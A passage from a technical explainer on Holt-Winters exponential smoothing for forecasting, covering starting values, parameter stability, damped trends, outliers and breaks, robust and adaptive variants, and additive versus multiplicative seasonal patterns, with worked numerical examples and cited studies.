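The choice of loss function made little difference either, except that minimising the median percentage error worked badly with Holt's method. Makridakis and Hibon concluded that the usual practice of starting from a least-squares line and minimising squared errors was good enough for automatic forecasting. They quote Gardner's suggestion that the fitted smoothing parameters compensate for different starting values. After a poor start, for example, a larger α brings the level back towards the data sooner.

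Their conclusion is less convincing for Holt's method, which has the same straight-line trend as Holt-Winters. The MAPEs for the best and worst starting values differed by only 0.2 percentage points one period ahead, but were 19.4% and 26.0% twelve periods ahead. Setting both the level and the trend to zero worked best on these series. But when Makridakis and Hibon repeated the test on 261 monthly telecommunications series, zero starting values had an average MAPE of 18.9%, compared with 9.1% for least-squares starting values.

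The study also left out Holt-Winters, because earlier work had found its forecasts very similar to those of Holt's method. Makridakis and Hibon smoothed seasonally adjusted data instead, so their results can't show whether the starting seasonal indices matter, even though these make up most of the starting values for monthly data.

Starting values probably matter in a short series. Each seasonal index is updated only once a year, so its starting value usually fades much more slowly than the starting level. It never fades if the seasonal smoothing parameter γ is 0, and with γ = 0.1 it still has a weight of 0.9³ = 0.73 after three years. If the first December index was 10 units too high, the forecast for the December after those three years will be about 7 units too high, assuming that the level and trend are right.

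An average over 1,001 series can hide such cases because one series' gain offsets another's loss. Makridakis and Hibon caution that their findings may not hold when an analyst studies a single series, and Chatfield's starting-value trials found sizeable differences for single series.

### When old observations outweigh recent ones

In simple exponential smoothing with α between 0 and 1, an observation's weight falls as it gets older. Additive Holt-Winters forecasts are also weighted sums of past observations, but some combinations of α, β and γ give weights that grow with age. Statisticians call a combination stable, or invertible, if the influence of the distant past dies out. Gardner reports that all values between 0 and 1 are stable for quarterly data, provided that the seasonal parameter is the δ of the new-level equation, but that some are unstable for monthly data.

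Hyndman, Akram and Archibald (2007), in *The admissible parameter space for exponential smoothing models*, worked out the exact region in which the influence of old data on the forecasts dies out. They call it the admissible region. For additive Holt-Winters with α and γ above 0 and no higher than 1, their conditions reduce to a limit on the product αβ, which they write simply as β:

0 < αβ < (2 − α − γ)(1 − cos θ)

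Here θ is the smallest positive angle for which α cot(θ/2) + γ cot(mθ/2) = 0. It lies between 180°/m and 360°/m, so a longer seasonal cycle means a smaller angle and a tighter limit. Three examples show the difference between monthly and quarterly data:

| α | β | γ | αβ | Limit for monthly data | Limit for quarterly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.09 |
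| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

All three combinations are stable for quarterly data, but only the first is stable for monthly data. With the second, the influence of an old observation on monthly forecasts eventually grows by about 6% a year. Halving β to 0.25 lowers αβ to 0.125 and makes this combination stable.

Archibald (1990), in *Parameter space of the Holt-Winters' model*, examined 406 monthly series and found that reasonable ways of fitting the multiplicative form sometimes produced parameters outside the stable region for the additive form. When this happened, values from the distant past affected the forecasts much more than recent ones did, and the forecasts were poor. Keeping the parameters within a smaller part of that region avoided the problem and improved the forecasts.

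Gardner also reports Archibald's finding that some parameter combinations near the edges of the 0-to-1 range pass the additive test but still give growing weights in the multiplicative form. Instability usually occurs when a parameter is close to 0 or 1, or when the trend or seasonal parameter is larger than the level parameter.

A practical check of monthly estimates can start with αβ. If γ is above 0 but no larger than α, and the two add up to no more than 1, any positive αβ below 0.11 is within the additive limit. Otherwise, Hyndman and colleagues recommend testing α and γ first and then calculating the roots of this equation, shown here without damping:

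λ^(m+1) + (α + αβ − 1)λ^m + αβ(λ^(m−1) + … + λ²) + (αβ + γ − 1)λ + (1 − α − γ) = 0

Every root, real or complex, must have an absolute value below 1. The R function ets applies this kind of test by default, keeping the parameters within both the conventional limits and the admissible region.

For the multiplicative form, an analyst can also test the weights directly by raising one observation from ten years ago by 1%, rerunning the method with the same starting values and parameters, and noting the change in the forecast. Raising an observation from last year by 1% should change the forecast more. If it doesn't, the analyst can refit with narrower limits on the parameters, which often makes the fit to past data only slightly worse.

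### How much history is enough

Software requires little history. The R function HoltWinters needs at least two seasonal cycles to calculate its own starting values. The SAS procedure FORECAST can accept as little as one cycle, but SAS's *Data Requirements* warns that results may be poor without "a good deal more" than the minimum. Minitab's *Enter your data for Winters' Method* recommends four or five cycles.

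Two seasonal cycles are barely enough data to estimate the unknowns. A quarterly series has eight: the first level, the first trend, three free seasonal indices and three smoothing parameters. Two years provide only eight observations, which leaves none for judging how noisy the series is. Two years of monthly data provide 24 observations for 16 unknowns, which is enough to calculate estimates, but each month appears only twice. If the second December was stronger than the first after allowing for the trend, the analyst can't tell whether the December pattern is changing or the difference was chance, so two years of data provide very little information about γ.

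The starting trend is just as sensitive to a single value. If the retail chain had sold 163 in its second Christmas quarter instead of 155, the starting trend from averages would have been 2.25 instead of 1.75, which would have added 10 to a forecast five years ahead.

Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, say that the minimum number of observations does not ensure adequate estimates of the seasonal pattern, because the extra data needed depend on the amount of noise. They consider the published tables of sample sizes too simple. The textbook section *Forecasting very short time series* likewise says there is no justification for the often-quoted minimum of 30 observations.

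A rough calculation shows how a longer history reduces the effect of noise on the seasonal indices. Suppose a monthly series has a constant seasonal pattern, a known trend and independent noise with standard deviation σ. An index averaged over k years has a standard error of σ × √(11 / 12k). If σ is 10 units, the standard error is 6.8 units after two years, 4.3 after five and 3.0 after ten. Two years may therefore be enough to establish that December sales are 100 units above the level, but not that March sales are 5 units above it.

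These figures assume the pattern never changes, which becomes less likely as the history gets longer. Makridakis and Hibon found no consistent relationship between the length of a series and its forecast errors, and thought changing patterns were the reason. For most monthly series, five years is a more sensible minimum than two, but an analyst with thirty years of data should check whether the early years still resemble the recent ones.

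### Refitting as new data arrive

Refitting means estimating the smoothing parameters again, and often the starting values too, as well as making the usual update. Gardner describes a 1998 study by Fildes and colleagues that compared arbitrary parameters, parameters fitted once and parameters refitted before every forecast. They used simple exponential smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend on the same 261 telecommunications series. Refitting every time was the most accurate, but Gardner doubted whether this would hold for less well-behaved series.

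More recent evidence suggests that updating a model every period often brings negligible gains. In *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) used two large sets of monthly and daily series to argue that such frequent updates may be unnecessary. Updating every period also requires more computation and makes forecasts less stable from one period to the next. *Do global forecasting models require frequent retraining?* (2025) summarises their result as showing that less frequent updates do not harm accuracy.

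For a long monthly series, refitting once a year is a reasonable default, with an extra refit if the errors become unusually large or keep the same sign. Refitting matters more when the history is short. A third year of data increases the observations for each season from two to three, and may greatly change parameters that two years could hardly determine.

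## How the trend is extended, and what happens when it bends or breaks

To forecast h periods ahead, Holt-Winters adds h times the latest trend to the level, so apart from the seasonal indices its forecast is a straight line that continues indefinitely. In the heating oil example, the level was 103.8 and the trend 2.18 per quarter after the dealer sold 118. The line rises by 26.16 over the next twelve quarters and by 87.2 over the next forty.

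An error in the slope causes a forecast error that grows in proportion to the horizon. If the dealer's sales are really still growing by 2 per quarter, the extra 0.18 makes the forecast 0.18 too high one quarter ahead, 3.6 too high after five years and 7.2 too high after ten. An error in the level has the same effect at every horizon.

Even a perfect estimate of today's slope helps little with a ten-year forecast if growth changes in the meantime. A retailer may run out of towns that need a new shop, or lose customers to a competitor. If a series cannot be negative, extending a falling trend eventually gives impossible values. For example, with a level of 100 and a trend of −3 per quarter, the forecast drops below zero after 34 quarters. A straight line is therefore safest over horizons much shorter than the time the trend usually takes to change.

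In *7.2 Trend methods*, another section of their textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos applied Holt's method to the annual number of air passengers in Australia. The fitted β was so small that the slope hardly changed from 2.10 million passengers a year. Using data up to 2016, the method forecast 74.60 million passengers for 2017 and 83.01 million for 2021, when pandemic travel restrictions stopped many people from flying. No method could have predicted the pandemic from those data, but Hyndman and Athanasopoulos also report that straight-line trends generally tend to forecast too high, especially at longer horizons.

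### The damped trend

In the 1980s, Gardner directed operations analysis at a US Navy support office, where forecasts of demand for repair and maintenance parts were often too high and led to excess stocks. With the statistician Ed McKenzie, he developed a version of exponential smoothing whose trend flattens out. Each period's forecast growth is a fraction φ of the growth in the period before, so the forecast h periods ahead is:

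forecast = ℓₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)·bₜ + seasonal index

If S is the sum in brackets, then φS contains the same powers moved up by one. Subtracting φS from S leaves only the first power and the one after the last, so (1 − φ)S = φ − φ^(h+1), and therefore:

S = φ(1 − φ^h) / (1 − φ)

When φ is below 1, φ^h shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, and the total growth approaches bφ / (1 − φ). With a trend of 2.18 and φ = 0.9, the limit is 19.62, so the dealer's level would never rise above 123.42. The table shows how much different values of φ add to the level:

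| φ | 4 quarters ahead | 12 quarters ahead | 40 quarters ahead | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 8.72 | 26.16 | 87.20 | None |
| 0.98 | 8.29 | 23.00 | 59.21 | 106.82 |
| 0.9 | 6.75 | 14.08 | 19.33 | 19.62 |
| 0.8 | 5.15 | 8.12 | 8.72 | 8.72 |

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos usually keep φ between 0.8 and 0.98. At the upper end, the forecast is almost a straight line for the first few years. The formulas in OTexts' *7.4 A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods* show that the same sum replaces h in the multiplicative form. According to Gardner, some programs start damping one period later. With φ = 0.9, the trend would then add 15.64 over twelve quarters instead of 14.08, so a reported φ means something slightly different in those programs.

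The damped version also shrinks the old trend at every update. In error form, the level and trend equations become:

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁ + αe

bₜ = φbₜ₋₁ + αβe

The table above holds the trend at 2.18 to isolate the effect of damping on the forecast. If the dealer had used the damped version from the start, the estimated trend would have been different too.

Gardner and McKenzie, in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, later gave the method a statistical rationale. In their model, the current slope continues into the next period with probability φ, and otherwise a random new slope, unrelated to the old one, replaces it. The expected growth from the current slope b is bφ^j in the jth period ahead, and adding these amounts over h periods gives the damped forecast. With φ = 0.9, a slope has a 10% chance of ending each quarter and a 28% chance of lasting another twelve quarters.

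Damping makes forecasts less accurate when growth continues. Suppose a series without seasons grows by exactly 2 every quarter, and an analyst applies the damped method with α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and φ = 0.9. Damping shrinks the trend estimate each quarter, and only a positive forecast error can raise it again, so the forecasts settle at 3.5 too low even one quarter ahead. Fitting φ to the data would avoid this, because values near 1 would give much smaller errors.

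### Tests of damping

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, compared damped and straight-line trends on the 1,001 competition series that Makridakis and Hibon later used to study starting values. They removed any seasonal pattern before forecasting and restored it afterwards, so both versions they tested were Holt's method, without the seasonal equation of Holt-Winters. They chose the parameters by minimising squared one-step errors, then forecast 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months ahead.

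Gardner later set the damped results beside those of automatic ETS, which other researchers had run on the same series. The average MAPEs were:

| Periods ahead | Damped trend on every series | Straight-line trend on every series | Automatic ETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 20.0% | 19.5% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% | 17.2% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
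| All horizons | 16.2% | 18.1% | 17.6% |

Damping made little difference to the error one period ahead but reduced it by about three percentage points at twelve and eighteen periods. The overall median errors were closer, at 8.4% for the damped trend and 8.8% for the straight line, which suggests that much of the gain came from avoiding very large errors on a minority of series. Automatic ETS could also choose trends that grow by a percentage each period, which may explain its poor result at eighteen months.

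Starting values mattered more than damping in this test. The competition's organisers had also run Holt's method, but their starting procedure often produced negative initial forecasts, and the average MAPE was 22.9%. Starting from a regression line instead reduced the error to 18.1%, and adding damping reduced it to 16.2%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from forecasting the trend well and how much from forecasting less of it. In the 1991 study by Makridakis and Hibon, simple exponential smoothing was as accurate on these series as the damped trend when both used the same kind of starting values. Unlike simple exponential smoothing, the damped trend can still follow a strong trend when φ is near 1.

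That flexibility mattered for the yearly series. In a subset of 111 series, Gardner and McKenzie found that the fitting procedure damped only about 20% of the yearly trends, most of which were strong. The damped and undamped versions were about equally accurate on those series. The procedure damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly trends, and there the damped version was more accurate. A commercial system called FORSYS, which damped the trend in every series, produced some extremely large errors because its forecasts fell well below series that kept growing.

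Gardner's comparison was closer on the 3,003 series of M3, a later forecasting competition. The damped trend had an average sMAPE of 17.2% on yearly data, against 18.5% for automatic ETS, and 9.3% against 9.9% on quarterly data. On monthly data it was slightly worse, at 14.6% against 14.5%. These results support the damped trend as a default for large collections of series, but they don't show that every series needs it.

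In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) examined which parameters the fitting procedure chose for the M3 series. The procedure chose φ between 0 and 1 for 84% of the series when the starting values came from the first five observations, and for 70% when they came from the whole fitting period. Holt's method with a straight-line trend that could change over time fit best for only 10% and 2% of the series, respectively. For about a quarter of the series, the best fit was an early trend that gradually died out and never revived.

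Gardner also describes a simulation of a US Navy distribution system with more than 50,000 items, based on nine years of demand and delivery records. With $420 million invested in inventory, the damped trend reduced the average delay in filling backorders by six days, or 19%, compared with simple exponential smoothing. The Navy chose to keep the delay unchanged and cut its inventory investment by $30 million instead. These results are better evidence of practical value than a small difference in MAPE, although they come from one organisation's spare parts.

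### Saturation and turning points

Many kinds of growth slow down as they approach a ceiling. For example, the share of households with an internet connection cannot exceed 100%. Suppose this share follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is steepest halfway to the ceiling, and that a trend method has estimated the current slope correctly. The forecasts ten years ahead would be:

| Share now | Current growth per year | Actual share in 10 years | Straight-line forecast | Damped forecast, φ = 0.9 | Damped limit |
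|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.16 points | 55.1% | 31.6% | 22.7% | 29.4% |
| 50% | 6 points | 91.7% | 110.0% | 85.2% | 104.0% |

The straight-line forecast is far too low when made at the start of the curve and reaches an impossible value when made from the middle. Damping makes the early forecast worse and the later one better. The damped forecast's limit of 104% is unrelated to the real ceiling because it depends only on the current level, slope and φ. An analyst who knows the ceiling can instead forecast the logarithm of share / (100 − share), which follows a straight line if growth is logistic. But the ceiling is often the hardest thing to estimate early in a new product's growth.

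Turning points cause a similar problem. Suppose the heating oil dealer's sales have been growing by 2 per quarter, apart from the seasonal pattern, and now start falling by 2 per quarter. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the estimated trend is still +0.14 after eight quarters of decline and turns negative only in the ninth. At the end of the eighth quarter, the forecast for a year later is 12.6 too high.

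A larger β would turn the trend sooner but also turn it when sales dipped by chance. Damping limits how far the old trend extends, but a damped upward trend still points upward. None of the three running estimates reflects the cause of a turn, such as a rise in interest rates or the spread of heat pumps, until sales have changed.

### A permanent jump and a one-off shock

A series can also break suddenly. Suppose that at the start of the year, when the level is 100 and the trend 2, the dealer wins a contract that adds 20 to sales in every quarter from then on. Sales otherwise follow their old path exactly. The method responds as follows:

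| Quarter | Sales | Forecast | Error | Trend after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 132 | 112.0 | +20.0 | 2.60 |
| Second | 119 | 105.6 | +13.4 | 3.00 |
| Third | 111 | 102.6 | +8.4 | 3.25 |
| Fourth | 138 | 133.4 | +4.6 | 3.39 |
| First of next year | 140 | 142.2 | −2.2 | 3.33 |

The level should absorb the whole jump of 20, but each positive error also makes the trend steeper and raises the index for that quarter. By the end of the first year, the level and trend together add 18.2 of the 20 to the next forecast. The first-quarter index adds another 4, which it gained when the contract began, so the forecast is too high.

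Long forecasts are affected much more. At the end of the first year, the estimated trend is 1.39 too steep, and the forecast five years ahead is 25.5 too high. Short forecasts don't improve steadily. The next three errors are between −1.3 and −1.5, but the error in the first quarter of the third year is −4.8. By then the level and trend have fully absorbed the jump, while the first-quarter index still contains 3.6 of it.

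Suppose instead there is no contract, but a strike cuts first-quarter sales by 40, from 112 to 72, and sales then return to their old path. The error of −40 lowers the level by 12, the trend by 1.2 and the first-quarter index by 8. The next three forecasts are too low by 13.2, 10.0 and 7.5 as the level and trend recover. A year after the strike, the first-quarter index is still 8 too low, and the forecast for that quarter is 13.6 too low. After two years, the first-quarter forecast is 6.8 too low.

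No fixed set of parameters works well for both events. Raising α to 0.8 cuts the second forecast error after the contract from 13.4 to 2.4, but makes the forecast after the strike 35.2 too low instead of 13.2.

### Adjusting known outliers

If the dealer knows about the strike, the simplest remedy is to replace the 72 with the forecast of 112, or to mark the quarter as missing. Either makes the error zero, so the level, trend and indices stay on their old path. The dealer should also keep the original figure, which is the true record of sales and may help in planning for another strike.

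A long disruption requires more judgement. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2024), in *Forecasting interrupted time series*, point out that someone must decide when it began and when normal conditions returned. Treating the disrupted observations as missing widens the prediction intervals, because the model has less information. Replacing them with estimates makes the intervals too narrow if the program treats the estimates as real observations.

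Software can search for outliers that nobody has identified. The function described in R Documentation's *Identify and replace outliers and missing values in a time series* separates out the seasonal pattern, finds unusual values and replaces them by drawing a straight line between their neighbours. This works less well for the newest observation, which has a neighbour on only one side and often matters most for the next forecast.

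Automatic cleaning can also remove real changes. If the dealer had replaced the 132 in the contract example, the method would have started adapting a quarter later. An analyst should look for the cause of an unusual value before replacing it.

### Robust versions

A robust version limits the effect of any single observation. Gelper, Fried and Croux (2010), in *Robust Forecasting with Exponential and Holt–Winters Smoothing*, replace each observation with a cleaned value before making the usual update:

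cleaned value = forecast + e, if e is between −kσ and +kσ

cleaned value = forecast − kσ or forecast + kσ, if e is below or above that range

Here σ is a running estimate of the usual size of the forecast errors, calculated so that outliers have little effect on it, and k is normally 2. If σ is 5, the method treats the strike's error of −40 as −10. The first-quarter index then falls by 2 instead of 8.

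Outliers also distort the choice of smoothing parameters, because one very large squared error can dominate the sum that the program minimises. This usually pushes α down. Gelper and colleagues therefore use a criterion that limits the contribution of large errors and calculate the starting values from medians.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated series at a time, each with 100 observations for fitting. The series had no seasonal pattern, so the standard method was Holt's. They also tried a common cleaning rule, which fits a line to recent data and replaces any value more than two standard deviations from it. The mean squared errors one period ahead were:

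| Simulated data | Holt's method | Cleaning rule, then Holt's method | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly changing trend, no outliers | 1.76 | 1.84 | 1.86 |
| Same, about 5% outliers in both directions | 7.00 | 2.43 | 2.10 |
| Same, about 5% outliers, all upward | 32.26 | 10.34 | 2.21 |
| Data from an ARIMA model, no outliers | 1.58 | 4.25 | 1.67 |

The robust version forecast almost as well as the standard one on clean data and much better when there were outliers. The cleaning rule was much riskier. On the clean ARIMA data, it more than doubled the squared error because it treated ordinary movements away from a straight line as outliers. Upward outliers lowered the standard fitting procedure's average α from 0.36 to 0.14 but hardly changed the robust procedure's.

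Gelper and colleagues also applied the additive Holt-Winters method to monthly sales of telephone extensions in part of Canada. A price promotion had produced two very large values just before the forecasts began. Over the next five months, the mean squared error was 2,423 for the standard method, 174 with the cleaning rule and 37 for the robust version. This case is about as favourable to a robust method as possible, and it covers only five forecasts of one series.

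Crevits and Croux (2017), in *Forecasting using Robust Exponential Smoothing with Damped Trend and Seasonal Components*, extended the method to fifteen ETS models and set k at 3. One of their simulations used additive Holt-Winters on ten years of quarterly data. The robust version's typical one-step error was about 5% larger than the standard version's when the data had no outliers, but a third the size of the standard version's when about 5% of the observations were outliers.

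Their results on real data were less encouraging. On the 3,003 M3 series, automatic ETS had an average sMAPE of 8.5% one period ahead, compared with 9.5% for the robust version. Fifteen months ahead, the figures were 17.0% and 21.5%. The medians were almost the same, so the robust version performed about as well on most series but made some much larger errors. Crevits and Croux recommend checking each series and using the robust version only if it contains outliers.

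Robust methods adapt more slowly than ordinary Holt-Winters to permanent jumps. With σ held at 5 and k = 2, the errors after the dealer wins the contract are 20, 16.7, 13.1, 9.2 and 3.3, compared with 20, 13.4, 8.4, 4.6 and −2.2 for ordinary Holt-Winters. This is because the robust method treats the real extra sales in the first three quarters as partly mistaken. The updating formula can also be a problem. Gelper, Croux and Fried, in *Computational aspects of robust Holt-Winters smoothing based on M-estimation*, found that the formula in a robust version from 1992 was unstable, and proposed another that gave smaller errors on average.

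### Adaptive parameters

Another approach is to change the smoothing parameters as the data change. An adaptive method might raise α after a large error, so that the level moves quickly to its new position, and lower it again when the errors are small. This helps after a permanent jump but worsens the response to a temporary disruption such as a strike.

Mentzer and Gomes's rule for additive Holt-Winters sets α equal to the latest absolute percentage error, up to a maximum of 1. When the dealer's contract begins, the error is 20 on sales of 132, so α is 0.15. In the strike quarter, the error is 40 on sales of 72, so α is 0.56. The rule therefore gives much more weight to the temporary shock from the strike than to the permanent jump from the contract.

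Gardner reports that this rule had the best results published up to 2005 on the 1,001 competition series. But on the M3 data, James Taylor found it was the worst exponential smoothing method he tested. Gardner could not explain the contradiction, which makes the rule hard to recommend.

Taylor's own method performed better, but it applies only to simple exponential smoothing. It recalculates α each period from the size of a recent error, V:

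α = 1 / (1 + exp(c + dV))

The analyst fits c and d to past data. When d is negative, large errors raise α, which suits a series whose level often jumps, while a positive d makes large errors lower α, which suits a series with many outliers. In 25,704 one-month-ahead forecasts of M3 series, this method had the lowest MAPE of those Taylor compared, although some others did better on different error measures. Gardner considered it the only adaptive method up to 2005 shown to improve significantly on a fixed α. The result doesn't show that a Holt-Winters method with three changing parameters would do equally well.

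Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar describe the simpler option of using large smoothing parameters throughout. This requires no information about when a break occurred, but the method soon discards the older seasonal pattern and may follow noise. They consider it most suitable when there is no reason to expect the series to return to its earlier behaviour.

### Restarting after a break

An analyst who knows that a change is permanent can adjust the level immediately. After the first quarter of the contract, the dealer could set the level to 100 + 2 + 20 = 122 and leave the trend and the four indices unchanged. The next forecast would be 122 + 2 − 5 = 119, which is exactly right. If the extra sales were temporary, the same adjustment would make that forecast 20 too high.

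Real data are noisy, so a single quarter also gives an uncertain estimate of the jump. Waiting for two or three quarters improves the estimate but leaves the forecasts too low in the meantime. The terms of the contract may indicate the size of the jump better than the first quarter's sales.

If the seasonal pattern has also changed, the analyst may have to discard the old data and wait at least two years before estimating everything again. For example, an oil dealer who starts supplying swimming pools may sell more in summer and need entirely new seasonal indices. The dealer probably wouldn't need new indices after winning another customer with the usual winter demand, although the seasonal swings may become larger.

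A regression can also estimate the size of a break by including a variable that is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar note that this keeps information about earlier seasonal patterns, and that the estimated effect can help in forecasting similar events. But the analyst must describe the event correctly, and the prediction intervals may be too narrow if the event has lasting effects that the variable misses. This approach also requires a different kind of model from Holt-Winters.

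### Planned events

Some breaks are known in advance. If the dealer signs the contract in December, the first-quarter forecast should include the extra 20. Gardner describes how Williams and Miller recommend making such adjustments inside the forecast equation. The adjusted forecast and actual sales are then both 132, so the error is zero and the trend and seasonal indices don't change.

Adding 20 to the finished forecast gives the same result in the first quarter but makes later forecasts too high. The method still forecast 112, so it records an error of 20 and starts to adjust for the jump. Its next forecast, 105.6, therefore already includes part of the contract. Adding 20 again counts that part twice and gives 125.6, when sales are only 119.

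For events that recur at irregular dates, such as promotions, Gardner describes an extension of Holt's method with an extra index that works like a seasonal one. Estimating this index requires several past events of the same kind. The forecast for a first event depends on human judgement, and *Trend damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2012) reports that people forecast too low when a series is rising and too high when it is falling. An analyst who adjusts a damped forecast by eye may damp the trend a second time, so it is safer to adjust only for the estimated effect of the event.

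## How the seasonal pattern is represented, and when it misleads

The additive and multiplicative forms of Holt-Winters differ most when the level changes a lot. If the heating oil dealer's level rose from 100 to 200 while the indices stayed the same, the additive form would forecast third-quarter sales of 200 − 15 = 185 and the multiplicative form 200 × 0.85 = 170.

### Choosing between additive and multiplicative

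A plot often settles the question by showing whether the seasonal swings widen in proportion to the level. The retail chain's three years of sales allow a simple numerical version of this check:

| Year | Average quarterly sales | Christmas quarter minus the average of the other three | Christmas quarter divided by that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115.0 | 40.0 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 122.0 | 44.0 | 1.40 |
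| 3 | 128.5 | 44.7 | 1.38 |

Sales and the Christmas gap both grew by 12% over the two years, while the ratio hardly changed, which favours the multiplicative form. But this evidence comes from only three Christmases. If sales at the last one had been 158 million dollars instead of 162 million, the gap would have been 40.7 million and the additive form would have looked at least as good.

Many economic series grow exponentially, and Pierce considers the multiplicative form most appropriate for them. Inflation contributes to the multiplicative pattern by enlarging every seasonal swing in money terms, even when the quantities sold stay the same. Nau (2014) points out in *Forecasting with adjustments for inflation and seasonality* that dividing by a price index removes much of the trend and stabilises the variance. An additive pattern may then be enough.

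Taking logarithms is an alternative to the multiplicative form. The logarithm of level × index is log level + log index, so proportional swings become swings of constant size, and the analyst can apply additive Holt-Winters to the logs. The trends differ, however, because a straight line in logs is constant percentage growth in the original units. If the level starts at 100 and grows by 2% a quarter, the forecast level is 149 after five years and 221 after ten, compared with 140 and 180 under a linear trend of 2 units a quarter.

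If the errors are symmetric on the log scale, converting the forecast back from logs gives the median of the possible outcomes, which is lower than their average. With normal errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2 in logs, the average is about 2% higher than the median, so a firm that adds up these forecasts for many products would underestimate total demand.

Some series fall between the additive and multiplicative forms. For example, the seasonal swings may be proportional to the square root of the level, growing by about 41% when the level doubles. Taking square roots of the data makes these swings roughly constant. The Box-Cox transformation, (y^ω − 1) / ω, covers the whole range between the two forms. With ω = 1 the pattern is unchanged, ω = 0.5 is equivalent to taking the square root, and the formula approaches the logarithm as ω approaches 0.

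Information criteria give a formal comparison of the additive and multiplicative forms. The best known, AIC, is 2k − 2 log L, where k is the number of estimated parameters and L is the likelihood. Both forms have the same k, so if both assume errors of constant variance, their AICs differ by n × log(ratio of their sums of squared errors), where n is the number of observations. With 60 monthly observations, a 5% smaller sum gives a difference of 3.1. The data are then about 4.7 times as probable under the better-fitting form, which is useful but far from conclusive evidence.

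This comparison is invalid if one model is fitted to the logs and the other to the original data, because their errors are in different units. The analyst can correct for this by subtracting the sum of the logged observations from the log model's log-likelihood, but it is usually easier to convert the log forecasts back to the original units and compare errors on held-back data.

### Series that come close to zero

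The multiplicative form divides each observation by its seasonal index, so a very small index magnifies small errors. Suppose that rainfall in a region with dry summers has a level of 50 mm a month and no trend, and that the July index is 0.04. The July forecast is 2 mm. With the heating oil parameters (α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2), three different Julys have these effects:

| July rainfall | New level | New trend | December forecast (index 2) |
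|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm, as forecast | 50 | 0 | 100 mm |
| 22 mm, after one storm | 200 | +15 | 550 mm |
| None | 35 | −1.5 | 55 mm |

In the multiplicative form, a July storm that brings 20 mm more rain than expected adds 450 mm to a December forecast of 100 mm, and a July shortfall of only 2 mm almost halves that forecast. In the additive form, with indices of −48 for July and +50 for December, the same storm raises the December forecast only from 100 to 109 mm. But the additive form can forecast negative rainfall. If a dry winter lowers the level to 45, the next July forecast is −3 mm.

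If every July in the starting period is dry, July's starting index is 0 and the level equation divides by zero. Taking logs also fails, because zero has no logarithm. Analysts sometimes add 1 to every observation first, but the forecasts then depend on an arbitrary constant, and adding 1 mm has a different effect from adding 1 inch. The same difficulties arise with pollutants whose concentrations often fall below what the instrument can detect. For such series, forecasting totals over longer periods may be safer, since three-month rainfall is zero much less often than monthly rainfall.

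### Adapting to a changing season

Holt-Winters revises each index only once per cycle, so it adapts slowly when the seasonal pattern changes. Suppose the dealer's customers start to use more oil in winter and less in summer, so that the true first-quarter index rises from +10 to +20 and the third-quarter index falls from −15 to −25. Growth continues at 2 per quarter, and there is no noise. The table compares the first-quarter errors of additive Holt-Winters with those of two alternatives:

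| Year after the change | Holt-Winters, γ = 0.2 | Pattern held fixed, γ = 0 | Last year's value plus 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 11.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 11.7 | 0 |

Holt-Winters has removed just over half of the error by the fifth year. With a fixed seasonal pattern, the error grows slightly because the summer shortfalls lower the level before each winter.

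The last column shows the idea behind seasonal differencing, a step often used in ARIMA models that replaces each observation with its change from the same season a year earlier. A forecast that sets this change to four quarters' growth, 8 units, adapts completely after one year. But it also includes all of last year's noise. If each observation contains independent noise with standard deviation σ, the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1.41σ even when nothing has changed. A year after the strike described earlier, this forecast would be 40 units too low, compared with 13.6 for Holt-Winters.

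A fixed pattern is less risky than the table suggests. OTexts' *9.5 Dynamic harmonic regression* describes seasonality as usually "remarkably constant", so holding it fixed is a serious disadvantage only for long series. Hyndman and colleagues showed that seasonal exponential smoothing models allow a much wider range of parameters than basic structural models, in which the level, trend and seasonal pattern each receive separate random shocks. They credit this wider range with better forecasts when the seasonal pattern changes quickly.

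### Correcting the drift in the indices

The dealer's additive indices summed to 1.2 after one update, and moving their average of 0.3 into the level did not change any forecast. The sum keeps drifting because each forecast error e adds γe to one index and nothing to the others, so the sum equals γ times the running total of past errors. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5, the average index will typically be about 1.6 units from zero after ten years of quarterly updates.

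Adding 10 to the level and subtracting 10 from every seasonal index gives exactly the same forecasts, so forecast errors can't be used to tell which version is right or to correct drift in the sum of the indices. Hyndman and colleagues found this instability in all the seasonal smoothing models they examined.

Archibald and Koehler (2003), in *Normalization of seasonal factors in Winters’ methods*, recommend making the correction every period. Gardner describes a running total they derived that lets an analyst keep the ordinary equations and correct at any time. In the additive form used here, it is:

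Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + γe / m

The analyst adds C to the level, subtracts C from each index and resets C to zero. In the heating oil example, C is 0.2 × 6 / 4 = 0.3.

For forecasting alone, changing a smoothing parameter has the same effect as correcting the indices, so continuous correction is never necessary in the additive form, as Ed McKenzie showed in *Renormalization of Seasonals in Winters' Forecasting Systems* (1986). The dealer's corrected level of 104.1 equals the old level plus trend, 102, plus 0.35 × 6. A method that corrects its indices every quarter and has a level parameter of 0.35 therefore gives the same forecasts as the uncorrected method with 0.3, as long as αβ and γ stay the same. A program that fits the parameters to the data makes this adjustment automatically.

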